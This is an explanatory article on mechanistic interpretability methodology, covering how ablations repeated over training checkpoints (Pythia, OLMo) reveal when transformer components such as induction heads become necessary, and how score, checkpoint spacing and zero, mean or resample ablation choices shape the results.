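# Ablation across training: when model components become required for a behaviour

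## What it means to ask when a component becomes required

An ablation study removes one part of a neural network and measures what the network can no longer do, much as neurologists learn what a region of the brain does from patients with an injury there. Most ablation studies of language models examine the finished model. But training starts from random numbers and adjusts them over many thousands of steps, and a part that the finished model needs may have contributed nothing halfway through. Some parts are required midway through training but not at the end. By repeating the same ablation on copies of the model saved during training, researchers can find out when a part became required for a behaviour and whether it remained so.

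Ablation belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies the computations inside a network as well as its inputs and outputs. Researchers are interested in when a component becomes required partly for safety reasons. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) points out that abilities sometimes appear abruptly as a model trains, so an undesired one could do the same. Someone who knew which components an ability depends on, and when they came into use, might see such a change coming. The evidence for this is still limited. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, reports that nearly all the work linking internal changes to later behaviour has studied training runs that had already ended.

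### The parts of a transformer

The models discussed here are transformers, the design behind most current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which contains several attention heads working in parallel, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block, which is a small conventional neural network. Attention heads move information between positions. For each token, a head computes weights over that token and the ones before it, uses them to combine information from those positions, and writes the result to the current position. The MLP block transforms the information at each position separately.

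Each of these parts adds its output to a running sum, and there is one such sum for every token position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call it the residual stream and treat it as the channel through which all the layers communicate. In a model with n layers, its final value at one position is

hₙ = h₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … + (aₙ + mₙ)

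where h₀ is the vector for the token itself, aₖ is the output of the attention block in layer k, and mₖ is the output of the MLP block in layer k. Each aₖ is in turn the sum of the outputs of that layer's heads. (The formula leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step.) The model converts hₙ into a score, or logit, for every token that might come next.

Ablation suits transformers well because their components add their outputs to a shared sum, the residual stream, so one term is easy to replace separately. The researcher runs the model but replaces one component's output with a value that carries no information, or the wrong information, about the current input. The component may be a head, an MLP block, a single neuron or a learned feature. The replacement may be zero, an average, or the component's output on another input, and this choice affects the result. The weights stay fixed,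 so training cannot compensate for the change. But later layers take the residual stream as input, so their outputs can change too, and the measured effect includes those changes.

An ablation can also remove the wrong thing. Most transformer code concatenates the outputs of a layer's heads and mixes them through a single matrix before adding them to the residual stream. Zeroing some channels after that mixing step removes part of every head's output instead of all of one head's. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compared this mistake with a correct ablation on a simple copying task. The effects that the two methods assigned to each head were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.057), and their lists of the five most important heads had no heads in common.

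### Necessity, sufficiency and the necessity curve

Ablation measures necessity, which is how much of a behaviour disappears when one component is removed and the rest of the model is left unchanged. Sufficiency is how far a component can produce the behaviour alone. Researchers usually test it with activation patching, which means copying a component's output from one run of the model into another. For example, a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome" and "The Louvre is in" with "Paris". If copying one MLP block's output from the Colosseum run into the Louvre run makes the model answer "Rome", that output was sufficient to switch the answer.

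Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use logic gates to show that neither property implies the other. Suppose component C drives the output and works only when both A and B send it the right signal. Ablating either A or B breaks the behaviour, so both are necessary. But on a corrupted input, restoring A alone doesn't bring the behaviour back, because B still sends the wrong signal. Now suppose C needs the right signal from only one of the two. Restoring either A or B brings the behaviour back, but ablating either one does no harm, because the other is enough. Anyone who ablated components one at a time in that model would conclude that neither A nor B mattered.

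Redundancy of this sort occurs in real transformers, where a backup head sometimes takes over part of the function of a head that a researcher has removed. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves, for an idealised one-block model, that different quantities govern the two tests and that neither bounds the other without further assumptions. A null result from an ablation therefore shows only that the model, in its present state, can do without the component.

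To follow necessity through training, a researcher needs checkpoints, which are saved copies of the weights from successive moments. Pythia and OLMo, two families of open language models, come with public sets of them. Write S(t) for the model's score on the behaviour at checkpoint t, and S(t without c) for its score at the same checkpoint with component c ablated. Then the necessity of c at t is

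N(c,t) = S(t) − S(t without c)

and the necessity curve is N(c,t) plotted against training steps or tokens. If a checkpoint gets 80% of test items right, and 55% with the head removed, then N is 25 percentage points. A value near zero means that removal makes no difference, and a negative value means that the model does better without the component, which happens more often than one might expect. Course notes from the Bau Lab, an interpretability research group, recommend just this kind of plot to students who want to know "when do components become necessary?"

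Before the model can perform the behaviour, N is close to zero for every component because there is no performance to lose. This flat stretch is not evidence about the components, so the curve can only be interpreted alongside S(t). N also depends on everything else in the model at that checkpoint. If a second head learns to do the same job as c, N(c,t) falls even though c has not changed. A falling curve can therefore mean that the component stopped working or that another component now does the same job, and the curve alone cannot distinguish the two.

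### An early example: pruning a translation model at every epoch

The idea of repeating an ablation during training goes back at least to *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (Michel, Levy and Neubig, 2019), which examined how many attention heads a transformer needs. Michel and colleagues gave each head a multiplier ξ, normally equal to 1, and set it to 0 to silence the head. In a large English-to-French translation model, they silenced the 96 heads of the encoder's self-attention (the part that reads the source sentence) one at a time. Only 8 of the 96 caused a statistically significant change in BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, and half of those changes were improvements. They described the other heads as redundant "given the rest of the model". That qualification matters because when they removed many heads together, across all layers, translation quality dropped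 sharply after about 20% were gone.

For the experiment on training, they trained a smaller model, with 6 layers and 8 heads per layer, to translate German into English. After every epoch (one pass through the training data), they removed heads in steps of 10% of the total, starting with the ones that seemed to matter least. They ranked the heads by the average size of the gradient of the loss with respect to ξ, which measures how strongly the model's error responds to a small change in the scaling of that head's output. They then recorded how much BLEU had fallen relative to the unpruned model of the same epoch.

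In epochs 1 and 2, quality fell in proportion to the share of heads removed, regardless of their rank. From epoch 10 onwards, the ranking mattered a great deal, and Michel and colleagues could remove up to 40% of the heads in rank order while keeping 85 to 90% of the original score. They concluded that the important heads are determined early in training, but not immediately.

This evidence is modest. It comes from one small model, and Michel and colleagues left a more principled investigation to later work. The straight-line decline in the first two epochs fits their reading that all heads mattered about equally at that stage, but it would also appear if the gradient were a poor guide to importance in a barely trained network. A comparison with heads removed in random order would have helped separate these readings. The experiment also measured how importance was spread over the heads, so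 it does not give the history of any particular head, which a necessity curve is meant to show. It is now mostly of historical interest, since current work tends to use models that predict the next token and to follow named components with a known function.

### Induction heads

These studies most often follow the induction head, a component that continues a pattern that has occurred before in the same text. If token A came up earlier with B after it, then at the next A the head attends to that B and raises its logit, the model's score for it as the next token. Olsson and colleagues illustrate this with the opening of *Harry Potter*. Once the name "Dursley" has appeared, a model with induction heads gets much better at completing it after "The Durs". This works for any A and B, including pairs that never occurred in the training data, so the standard test uses sequences of random tokens repeated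 once. A head counts as an induction head if it attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence (prefix matching) and its output raises that token's logit (copying).

The mechanism normally needs two heads in different layers. A previous-token head in an earlier layer records at each position which token came just before. The induction head, in a later layer, attends to positions where the recorded token matches the current one. A standard single-layer transformer cannot implement this, and Olsson and colleagues found that one-layer models never formed induction heads.

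Olsson and colleagues also found that induction heads form abruptly, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, which makes them convenient to study. In-context learning, their term for the model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text, jumps in the same window. They measured it by how much lower the loss (the prediction error) is at the 500th token of a passage than at the 50th. This gap grew from under 0.15 nats (the unit of loss) before the window to about 0.4 afterwards. The study covered 34 models, with one training run each, and more than 50,000 ablations of single heads. In small models made only of attention layers, nearly all of the in-context learning depended on induction heads from the start of the window to the end of training. Olsson and colleagues consider the ablation evidence only suggestive on whether these heads are the main mechanism in small models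 with MLP blocks, and they did no ablations on their full-scale models, which had up to 13 billion parameters.

Later work found that a behaviour can stop depending on heads that formed early in training. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) zeroed groups of heads in Pythia 1B and measured the model's accuracy on repeated synthetic sequences. Removing one group lowered accuracy by 10.2 percentage points at the checkpoint where the circuit formed. At the final checkpoint, removing the same heads raised accuracy by 0.3 points, no worse than removing random heads from the same layers. The model could still do the task by then, but it was using other heads.

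### Required for running, required for learning

"Required" can mean two things that are easy to confuse. A component is required for running a behaviour at checkpoint t if the model frozen at that checkpoint fails at the behaviour without it. It is required for learning the behaviour if a model that trains without using it doesn't acquire the behaviour, or acquires it late or badly. N(c,t) measures whether a component is required for running the behaviour. To test whether it is required for learning, the researcher has to suppress the component during a new training run and compare the result with a normal run.

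A component can be required for running a behaviour without being required for learning it, and vice versa. If one head does all the copying in a finished model, ablating it removes the ability, so the head is required for running. But networks begin training with many similar heads, and if a researcher had disabled this one from the first step, another might well have learned to copy instead. In that case the head was never required for learning. Conversely, a head might do something useful early in training that other components build on, and then fall out of use. Ablating it in the finished model would not affect the ability, but suppressing it from the start might have prevented the model from learning it.

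Testing more checkpoints does not show whether a model needed a component to learn a behaviour. Each point on a necessity curve comes from a frozen copy of the model, so it shows only whether that copy needs the component to perform the behaviour. Barez and colleagues argue that ablating an induction head in the final model shows that it is necessary at that checkpoint, but does not support the stronger claim that the circuit's formation caused the ability to develop.

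A circuit that forms when a capability emerges may not be necessary for it, because a third change could cause both. The Bau Lab notes tell students that such a circuit is probably necessary, which is too strong. Olsson and colleagues consider a common cause for their own result. The model may learn at that moment how to combine layers in general, which would produce induction heads along with several other mechanisms that improve in-context learning. To test the connection, they altered the architecture so that a single layer could do what an induction circuit does. One-layer models then gained the in-context learning that they otherwise lack, and deeper models gained it earlier. Ablating a frozen checkpoint cannot provide this kind of evidence about learning. However, the experiment shows only what happens when the mechanism becomes easier to form, and a model that could not form it might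 still have gained the same ability another way.

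## Choosing the behaviour, the score and the checkpoints

The shape of a necessity curve depends on the score and checkpoints researchers choose, as well as on the component. A poor choice of score or checkpoints can by itself create a rise or fall in the curve. It is safer to fix the behaviour, the score and the checkpoints before looking at any ablation results.

### Prompts in pairs

A behaviour such as "knowing grammar" is too vague to test by ablation, so researchers narrow it down to a set of prompts with known right answers. They usually write each prompt in two versions. The clean version calls for the behaviour. The corrupted version changes the detail that determines the answer, so that a different token becomes right, and keeps the rest of the wording as close as possible. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs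 such as "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet", where the next word changes from "is" to "are". The right answer to the corrupted prompt serves as the wrong answer when scoring the clean one, and some kinds of ablation also take their replacement values from the corrupted version.

The choice of corruption determines what the test measures. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) corrupt an addition problem by substituting another problem in the same format, and a logical expression by changing one element so that its truth value flips. For multiple-choice questions, they reorder the options, which changes the correct letter but not the question. From comparing the original and reordered versions, a researcher can learn a good deal about how the model finds the correct letter, but much less about where it stores the scientific fact behind the answer.

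Researchers also need one set of prompts for finding components and another for measuring their necessity. A head picked for its large effect on certain prompts will tend to have a larger effect on those prompts than on new ones. Li and Subramani search for components on 1,000 examples per task and measure the ablations on 200 others, while Yao and colleagues use 400 pairs for the search and 192 for the measurement. The held-out prompts should stay the same at every checkpoint. *Brain in a Vat* (2023) points out that training data from the internet may already contain the questions in existing benchmarks, so a rising score could come from memorisation. Prompts generated from templates or random tokens mostly avoid this problem.

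Scoring sentences in pairs also reveals when a model ignores the prompt. At training steps 256 and 512, the Pythia models in the agreement study preferred the singular verb whatever the subject was. Such a model gets half the items right if each sentence is scored separately. Yao and colleagues counted a pair as correct only if the model got both sentences right, and by that standard every model scored below 2% at those steps.

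### Accuracy, log-probability, loss and logit difference

All the usual scores start from the logits. If zᵢ is the logit of token i, the model's probability for that token is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Accuracy is the share of prompts on which the right token has the highest logit or, in a looser version, a higher logit than one chosen wrong token. Log-probability is log p for the right token. Loss is the same quantity with the sign reversed, averaged over prompts or over ordinary text. Logit difference is z for the right token minus z for a chosen wrong one. Since the denominator is the same for both tokens, it cancels, and the logit difference equals log p(right) − log p(wrong).

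Logit difference suits ablation because components add their outputs to the residual stream, and the logits depend almost linearly on that sum. By contrast, Heimersheim and Nanda note that a component adding 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), which studied a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on multiple-choice questions, adds that logits reveal components that suppress an option, whereas a probability already near zero barely changes. The paper still uses both scores because they provide complementary information.

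The choice of score can change which part of a model looks important. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) patched the MLP outputs of GPT-2 XL while the model recalled facts. The last token of the subject's name looked considerably more important when the score was probability than when it was logit difference.

Logit difference ignores every token except two. Early in training, a model may give "is" a higher logit than "are" in the right places but still give most of its probability to "of", so it wouldn't show the behaviour when generating text. Accuracy over the full vocabulary detects this. Heimersheim and Nanda generally recommend continuous scores but consider accuracy well suited to confirming a finding, since getting the question right is in some sense what researchers care about.

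Accuracy and the average log-probability gap can move in opposite directions. In the agreement study, Pythia 1B's average gap in favour of the right verb grew from 3.21 to 3.48 between step 2,000 and the end of training, while its accuracy fell from 99.0% to 94.8%.

### How a threshold makes a gradual change look sudden

Accuracy counts a prompt as correct only when the right token's logit exceeds the wrong token's. In an invented example, the logit difference on every prompt is −0.9, −0.3, 0.3 and 0.9 at four successive checkpoints. The logit difference rises by 0.6 each time, but accuracy is 0%, 0%, 100% and 100%. Real prompts differ in difficulty, so the jump in accuracy is less abrupt but still present.

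Long answers have a similar effect. If a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets a ten-token answer entirely right with probability p¹⁰. As p rises through 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, p¹⁰ goes from 0.6% to 3%, 11% and 35%. If only a few checkpoints fall on this curve, the rise looks like a jump.

Schaeffer and colleagues made this argument in 2023 about abilities that seem to appear suddenly as models get larger. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises the argument as saying that the jumps appear under accuracy or exact match, while loss and token probability improve smoothly. The arithmetic is the same for training steps as for model size.

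Other researchers dispute how much this explains. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) maintains that some discontinuities remain when the score is changed, for instance in modular arithmetic and French–English translation. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) objects that a smooth score may measure the wrong thing. It argues that a score for multiple-choice questions should reflect whether the model can distinguish the right option from the wrong ones, which the probability of the right option alone doesn't show.

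The paper illustrates the problem with the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities for each option (lower is better). It describes two models that ignore the question and score 1.5 and 0.75. With four options, those are the average scores of a model that is always certain of the same letter and one that gives every letter 25%. A model that moves from the first habit to the second halves its score without learning anything about the questions. A logit difference averaged over pairs of clean and corrupted prompts would stay at zero, because a fixed preference for one letter raises the difference on one prompt and lowers it by the same amount on the other.

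A smooth score can hide the arrival of an ability, while a thresholded score such as accuracy can exaggerate it. If a necessity curve jumps when measured by accuracy, it makes sense to plot the logit difference for the same prompts and see whether it jumps too.

### Dividing by the model's own preference

A drop of 1 in logit difference means more when the model started at 1.5 than when it started at 6. Many studies therefore report a fraction. Yao and colleagues use

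Nec = (G − G_ablated) / G

where G is the intact model's average preference for the right answer, in their case the log-probability gap, and G_ablated is the same average with the component ablated. A value of 0 means that nothing changed and 100% that the preference disappeared. Above 100%, the model now prefers the wrong answer. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) uses a ratio of this kind under the name fractional logit difference decrease, and argues that it reflects the success of an intervention better than the share of predictions that flip.

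The ratio works well on a finished model but is unreliable early in training, when G is close to zero, as these invented numbers show.

| Invented case | G | G_ablated | Raw effect (G − G_ablated) | Nec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | 0.02 | −0.01 | 0.03 | 150% |
| Same checkpoint, another sample of prompts | −0.02 | −0.05 | 0.03 | −150% |
| Late checkpoint | 3.4 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 50% |

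The ratio makes the component seem three times as necessary at the early checkpoint as at the late one, but the raw effect is more than fifty times larger at the late one. The ratio in the middle row is even more misleading, because a small shift in G, well within what a different sample of prompts might produce, turns 150% into −150% even though the component's effect is unchanged. Yao and colleagues leave the earliest checkpoints out of their rankings of heads for this reason.

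A ratio can also change when the component hasn't. If a head always contributes 1 to the gap G, its Nec falls from 50% to 25% as other components raise G from 2 to 4. The fall correctly reflects the head's smaller share of the gap, but it doesn't show that the head contributes less.

Researchers should therefore report the raw effect and G alongside the ratio. They should decide in advance how far above zero G must be, and leave the ratio blank where G falls short. Ratios that divide by accuracy have the same problem. Li and Subramani compare the ablation with a random control, then divide by the intact model's accuracy, and their curves have gaps where that accuracy is zero.

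### Floors and ceilings

Floor and ceiling effects can remain even without the division. A necessity curve is flat at the start because the model has no ability to lose yet, which is a floor effect. A ceiling effect occurs when ablation damages a model that performs almost perfectly, but the model still gets every item right.

Accuracy has both problems. In the invented example below, one head adds exactly 1 logit to the right answer's margin at every checkpoint. The margin is the right token's logit minus the highest logit among all other tokens. Across prompts, it is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the model answers correctly whenever it is above zero.

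| Average margin, intact | Average margin, head ablated | Accuracy, intact | Accuracy, head ablated | Drop in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −4 | 0% | 0% | 0 points |
| −1 | −2 | 16% | 2% | 14 points |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 69% | 31% | 38 points |
| 2 | 1 | 98% | 84% | 14 points |
| 4 | 3 | 100% | 100% | 0 points |

The head's contribution stays the same throughout training, but judged by accuracy, it appears to become important halfway through and then fall out of use. Before claiming that a component stopped being required, researchers have to rule out the possibility that its contribution never changed, which they can't do with an accuracy curve alone.

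Log-probability and loss saturate too. In an example from *Forbidden Facts* (2023), the correct token's logit must rise by 9.22 to take a prediction from 99% to 99.9999%, but its log-probability changes by only 0.01 nats. An ablation that undid this rise would barely change the loss, but it would reduce the logit difference by 9.22.

Changing the score doesn't help when the model can't do the task at all. Li and Subramani had this problem with OLMo-2-1B, which has 1.2 billion parameters. They tested ten checkpoints from a run of about 4 trillion tokens. Eight came from the main stage of training and two from anneals, which are short final phases with a falling learning rate and about 51 billion tokens of curated data each. For most of the main stage, the model stayed near chance on two-digit addition, on science questions from the ARC benchmark, and on CopyColors, a multiple-choice task about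 the colours of objects in a short passage. The anneals then raised accuracy on addition from 2% to 37%, on the easier ARC questions from 27% to 60%, and on CopyColors from 38% to 98%.

Li and Subramani conclude that necessity on these tasks is hard to measure for most of the main stage, though it could be measured much earlier on a task about completing a sentence with the right name. If a curve stayed flat for 4 trillion tokens and rose at the anneals, the rise would mark the point at which measurement became possible, even though it would look like a late onset. The cause of the jump is also uncertain because the training data changed at the same time. Li and Subramani think the new mixture probably emphasised material resembling the tests.

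Researchers can avoid this with little compute by scoring the intact model at every checkpoint before ablating anything, and dropping behaviours that it acquires too late. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) provides a guide for small models. Its models of 14 million to 410 million parameters all performed at chance on ARC's harder questions and three other difficult benchmarks. On easier benchmarks such as SciQ, a set of science questions, their answers stopped being random at around step 1,000. For every size below 410 million, average accuracy then fell between steps 10,000 and 100,000. In such a model, a component's effect on accuracy may shrink late in training only because the model has got worse at the task.

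### Which checkpoints exist

Few research groups can afford to train a language model for an ablation study, so most depend on checkpoints others have released. The most popular source is *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023), which provides models of eight sizes, each trained once on the full dataset and once with near-duplicates removed. Within each version of the dataset, all eight sizes were trained on the same text in the same order. Each model has 154 checkpoints: one from before training, ten at powers of two from step 1 to step 512, and one every 1,000 steps from step 1,000 to step 143,000. Each step covers 2,097,152 tokens.

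PolyPythias adds nine further runs at each of five small sizes, with the same 154 checkpoints. The new runs differ from the originals in their random starting weights and the composition of their batches. Comparing the runs shows how much an onset date varies, but not how much of that variation comes from each cause. Van der Wal and colleagues point out the limits of other collections with several runs. One has ten GPT-2 runs with 600 checkpoints each, but in only two sizes. Another has ten runs of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, but its checkpoints are not public.

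| Models | Parameters | Training tokens | Earliest checkpoint after training starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 70 million to 12 billion | 300 billion | 2 million tokens |
| PolyPythias | 14 million to 410 million | 300 billion | 2 million tokens |
| OLMo 1B | about 1 billion | 3 trillion | 2 billion tokens |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 7 billion, of which 1 billion active per token | 5.1 trillion | 20 billion tokens |

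The OLMo and OLMoE rows come from *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, which compared both models with Pythia 1B. Checkpoints can't show exactly when a component formed if it was already present in the first one. OLMoE already had at least five strong induction heads at 20 billion tokens, so its public checkpoints show only that these heads formed before then.

OLMo 2 poses a different problem because each of its anneals changes the data and the learning rate together, so the anneal checkpoints do not simply continue the earlier curve. Li and Subramani mark this break with a vertical line in their plots, and necessity plots for any model with several training stages should include one too.

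Early checkpoints also need more numerical precision. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* had to use 32-bit numbers for the early Pythia checkpoints because some attention values were too small for the 16-bit format, which made the ratios based on them undefined. Low precision can also hide small effects on logits. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, neighbouring values between 8 and 16 are 0.0625 apart, so two logits in that range cannot differ by 0.02.

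### How spacing limits a date

Checkpoints can be spaced logarithmically, each at a fixed multiple of the previous step count, or linearly, a fixed number of steps apart. Much of a model's learning happens in the first few per cent of training, which a linear grid may miss. A logarithmic grid covers that period but leaves large gaps later on. Pythia's schedule combines the two, but it has few checkpoints just after the switch from logarithmic to linear spacing. Only one, at step 2,000, lies in the window in which Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form, which was 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, or about steps 1,190 to 2,380 in Pythia.

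Researchers often test only some of the public checkpoints to save computation, which can change their estimate of when a component first appears. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* tested ten checkpoints of Pythia 1B and counted a head as part of the induction circuit if it attended to the right token at least 50 times as strongly as to others. None of the ten checkpoints fell between steps 512 and 3,000, and the first such heads appeared at step 3,000, after about 6 billion tokens. But the paper's noise check included step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens, and the strongest head there already scored 125. The choice of checkpoints therefore changes the estimate of when the first strong induction head appeared by a factor of three.

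Sparse sampling can also make a change look abrupt. The paper reports a sharp transition in OLMo 1B, where the share of heads that attend mainly to the first token rose from 7.4% to 70.3% between two neighbouring checkpoints in its sample. Those checkpoints are 147 billion tokens apart, about half of Pythia's training run. The rise could have been steady over that interval and still have looked sudden on a logarithmic axis.

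Widely spaced checkpoints can also miss changes late in training. The same ten-point grid has no Pythia checkpoint between steps 38,000 and 143,000. Biderman and colleagues found a marked change in larger models during that interval. After step 65,000, models with at least 2.8 billion parameters began to do better on questions whose terms were frequent in the training data.

An onset date is therefore an interval, from the last checkpoint at which the component failed the criterion to the first at which it passed, and researchers should report both ends. They can narrow the interval as far as the released checkpoints allow by testing a coarse, logarithmically spaced set first, then every available checkpoint near the change. Even then, they would miss a component that was required only between two saved checkpoints.

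## What zero, mean and resample ablation each remove

Computing a necessity curve also requires choosing a replacement for the ablated component's output. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) points out that a transformer has no null value, meaning an output that later layers would treat as the absence of information, so no choice is neutral. An attention head always writes something, because its attention weights add up to 1 and its output is a mixture of the information at the positions it attends to. Later layers process a replacement value as they would any other output.

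The methods are easiest to compare if we split the output in two. Let a(x) be the component's output on input x, m its average over some set of inputs, and d(x) whatever is left:

a(x) = m + d(x)

Since m is the same for every input, later layers can't use it to tell inputs apart. All the information about x is in d(x), which averages to zero. For example, a head that helps a model choose between "is" and "are" might write 6 when the subject is plural and 2 when it is singular. If both kinds of prompt are equally common, m is 4 and d(x) is +2 or −2. A real head writes a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers, but the split works the same way.

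| Ablation | Value written in place of a(x) | Change in the output |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −m − d(x) |
| Mean | m | −d(x) |
| Random resample | a(x′), where x′ is an input drawn independently of x | d(x′) − d(x) |
| Counterfactual resample | a(x̃), where x̃ is an edited version of x | d(x̃) − d(x) |
| Counterfactual mean | m̃, the average of a(x̃) over many edited inputs | m̃ − m − d(x) |
| Optimal | c*, the constant that least harms performance | c* − m − d(x) |

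If V is the average squared size of d(x), the average squared change is V for mean ablation, 2V for random resampling and |m|² + V for zero ablation. For the imagined head, these values are 4, 8 and 20. But a small change can do a lot of damage, and a large one can be harmless if later layers are insensitive to it.

### Zero ablation also removes the constant

Zeroing a component removes its whole contribution and shows how well the model does without it. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes this as "a clear test of necessity". However, the test can't show whether the model needed d(x), m or both. Li and Subramani, who use zero ablation for their main results, acknowledge that zero is arbitrary and that there is no reason to expect it to be neutral.

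An invented case shows how much this can matter. Suppose a component writes 4 on every input, and a neuron in a later layer computes

max(0, u + a − 4)

where u is a useful signal from elsewhere in the model. During training, the neuron's bias of −4 has come to cancel the component's constant output, so the neuron passes on u whenever u is positive. With the component zeroed, the neuron computes max(0, u − 4) and outputs nothing unless u exceeds 4. Performance may collapse, even though the component never carried any information about the input. Mean and resample ablation would show no effect at all, because d(x) is zero. The model does depend on this component, but only in the way it depends on a bias term, and any other source of a constant 4 would do equally well. Olsson and colleagues warn of this problem in models with MLP blocks, where removing a head may "break" neurons by shifting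 their effective bias although the head has no meaningful role.

Layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream before each block reads it, can extend the damage to the signal from the rest of the model. Suppose the residual stream is the sum of two vectors at right angles, one of length 3 from the rest of the model and one of length 4 that the component always writes. Their sum has length 5, so rescaling it to length 1 shrinks the first vector to length 0.6. Zeroing the component leaves only the first vector, which is then rescaled to length 1, so every later block reads it at 1.67 times its usual strength.

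*Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) calls zero ablation the more aggressive method for a similar reason. Components share the residual stream, so zeroing an irrelevant one can disturb relevant ones in later layers. The paper aimed to cut a model down to the parts that one task needs, and it had to keep more components with zero ablation than with mean ablation to maintain good performance.

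But zeroing can also make a model look better. *Through the Looking Glass* identified the components behind a prediction, kept only those, and replaced everything else. The prediction stayed the same in 33% of cases when the replacement was zero and in 3% when it was a resampled value. The paper attributes this to zeroing also removing the components that lower the predicted token's logit, which can leave that logit higher than in the intact model. This experiment tested sufficiency, but zeroing a single component can have the same effect if its constant output lowers the right answer's logit.

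Zero is a natural choice for a network trained with dropout, which sets randomly chosen outputs to zero at each training step. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, point out that such a network learns to cope with zeros as a sign of missing information. However, dropout also encourages the network to spread each computation over many components, so ablating a single component reveals less about where a behaviour is located.

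### Mean ablation depends on which inputs are averaged

Mean ablation removes only d(x) and leaves m in place. It tests whether the model needs the component to distinguish between the inputs used to compute the mean, called the reference set. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that mean and resample ablation remove the information that varies across the reference set and keep what is constant. This lets a researcher isolate a narrow task while leaving general grammar processing intact.

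This also means that m and d(x) depend on the reference set as well as the component. Suppose the reference set consists of subject–verb agreement prompts, half singular and half plural. Every prompt stops where a verb is due, so if the component encodes that a verb is due, m includes this information and the ablation preserves it. The ablation removes only the information about whether the subject is singular or plural. If the researcher averages over ordinary web text instead, most positions don't precede a verb, so the ablation also removes the information that a verb is due. The component may then look more necessary for agreement, although neither the model nor the test prompts have changed.

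An unbalanced reference set can hide a component's importance. If the reference set contains only plural prompts, the imagined head's mean output is 6, the same value it normally writes on a plural prompt. Mean ablation would then have no effect on plural prompts, and a researcher who tested only those would conclude that the head was irrelevant.

Published studies using mean ablation have averaged over different inputs. When Li and Subramani checked their results with mean ablation, they averaged over the task's corrupted inputs. Li, Davies and Nadeau (2023), in *Circuit Breaking*, averaged over the training set. A broad average made sense because they wanted to stop GPT-2 small from producing toxic text while preserving its performance on everything else.

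Li, Davies and Nadeau also ablated individual edges, which are connections from one component to a later one. To ablate an edge, they replaced the earlier component's term in the sum that the later component reads, and left that term unchanged everywhere else. This shows whether the later component depends on the earlier one's output, which is a narrower question than whether the behaviour depends on the earlier component at all.

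If the reference set contains n randomly chosen inputs, the estimate of m still includes a remnant of their individual d values, with an average squared size of V/n. With n = 1, mean ablation becomes random resampling. Li and Janson used 20,000 samples, which makes the remnant negligible.

### Averages at each position

A component produces a separate output at every token position, so the researcher must also choose between one mean for all positions and one for each. If the prompts share a template, the subject might always be at position 2 and the verb due at position 5. Per-position means preserve the component's average output at each of these positions. A single mean removes the differences between positions, so it is a more drastic ablation.

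Separate means for each position become unreliable when prompts differ in length. If only one prompt in the reference set reaches position 20, the mean at position 20 is that prompt's output, so the ablation changes nothing there. Li and Janson had this problem with a set of prompts built from several templates. They computed separate means up to the length of the shortest prompt and one pooled mean for all later positions.

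Li and Janson also left the first position unablated. In their setup it holds a padding token that is the same in every sequence, so the component's output there contains no information about the prompt. Heads may attend to this token when nothing else in the text gives a strong signal, and Li and Janson regard it as part of the architecture. Mean ablation wouldn't change the output at this position, but zero ablation would. Two experiments reported as zero ablation may therefore differ in whether they zeroed the first position.

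A more basic weakness of the mean is that the component may never output it. The imagined head outputs only 2 and 6, so later layers have never had to process the mean, 4. Li and Janson show that the mean is the best constant replacement when the rest of the model responds linearly to the component and error is measured as squared distance. Most of a transformer isn't linear, so the mean can be an arbitrarily poor replacement.

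*Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024) instead proposes peak ablation, which sets a neuron to its most common activation value. The researcher sorts the neuron's activations into narrow bins and uses the value of the fullest bin. This suits neurons whose activations cluster around a single value. The imagined head has two equally common values, and using either one on every input would mark every subject as singular or every subject as plural.

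### Resampling replaces information with wrong information

Resample ablation runs the model on another, randomly chosen input x′, records the component's output, and writes it into the run on x. The inserted value is one the component actually produces, but the rest of the model is still processing x, so the combination may never occur in normal use. For example, if x has a plural subject and x′ a singular one, later layers receive "singular" from the ablated head and "plural" from the others.

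Li and Janson distinguish two ways that replacing a component's output can harm performance. Deletion removes information about the input x. Spoofing inserts false information, which may make the model treat x as a different input, or may conflict with the output of other components and produce activations unlike any in training.

Resample ablation can remove a component's information and also spoof it, by giving the model false information about the input. For example, a classifier might have two possible inputs and rely on one component to tell them apart. Without that component's information, a sensible model would give each label a probability of 50%, for a loss of 0.69 nats. If the researcher instead replaces the component's output with its output on the other input, the model becomes certain of the wrong label and the loss is infinite. The model has lost the same information about the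 input in both cases, so any loss above 0.69 nats is due to spoofing.

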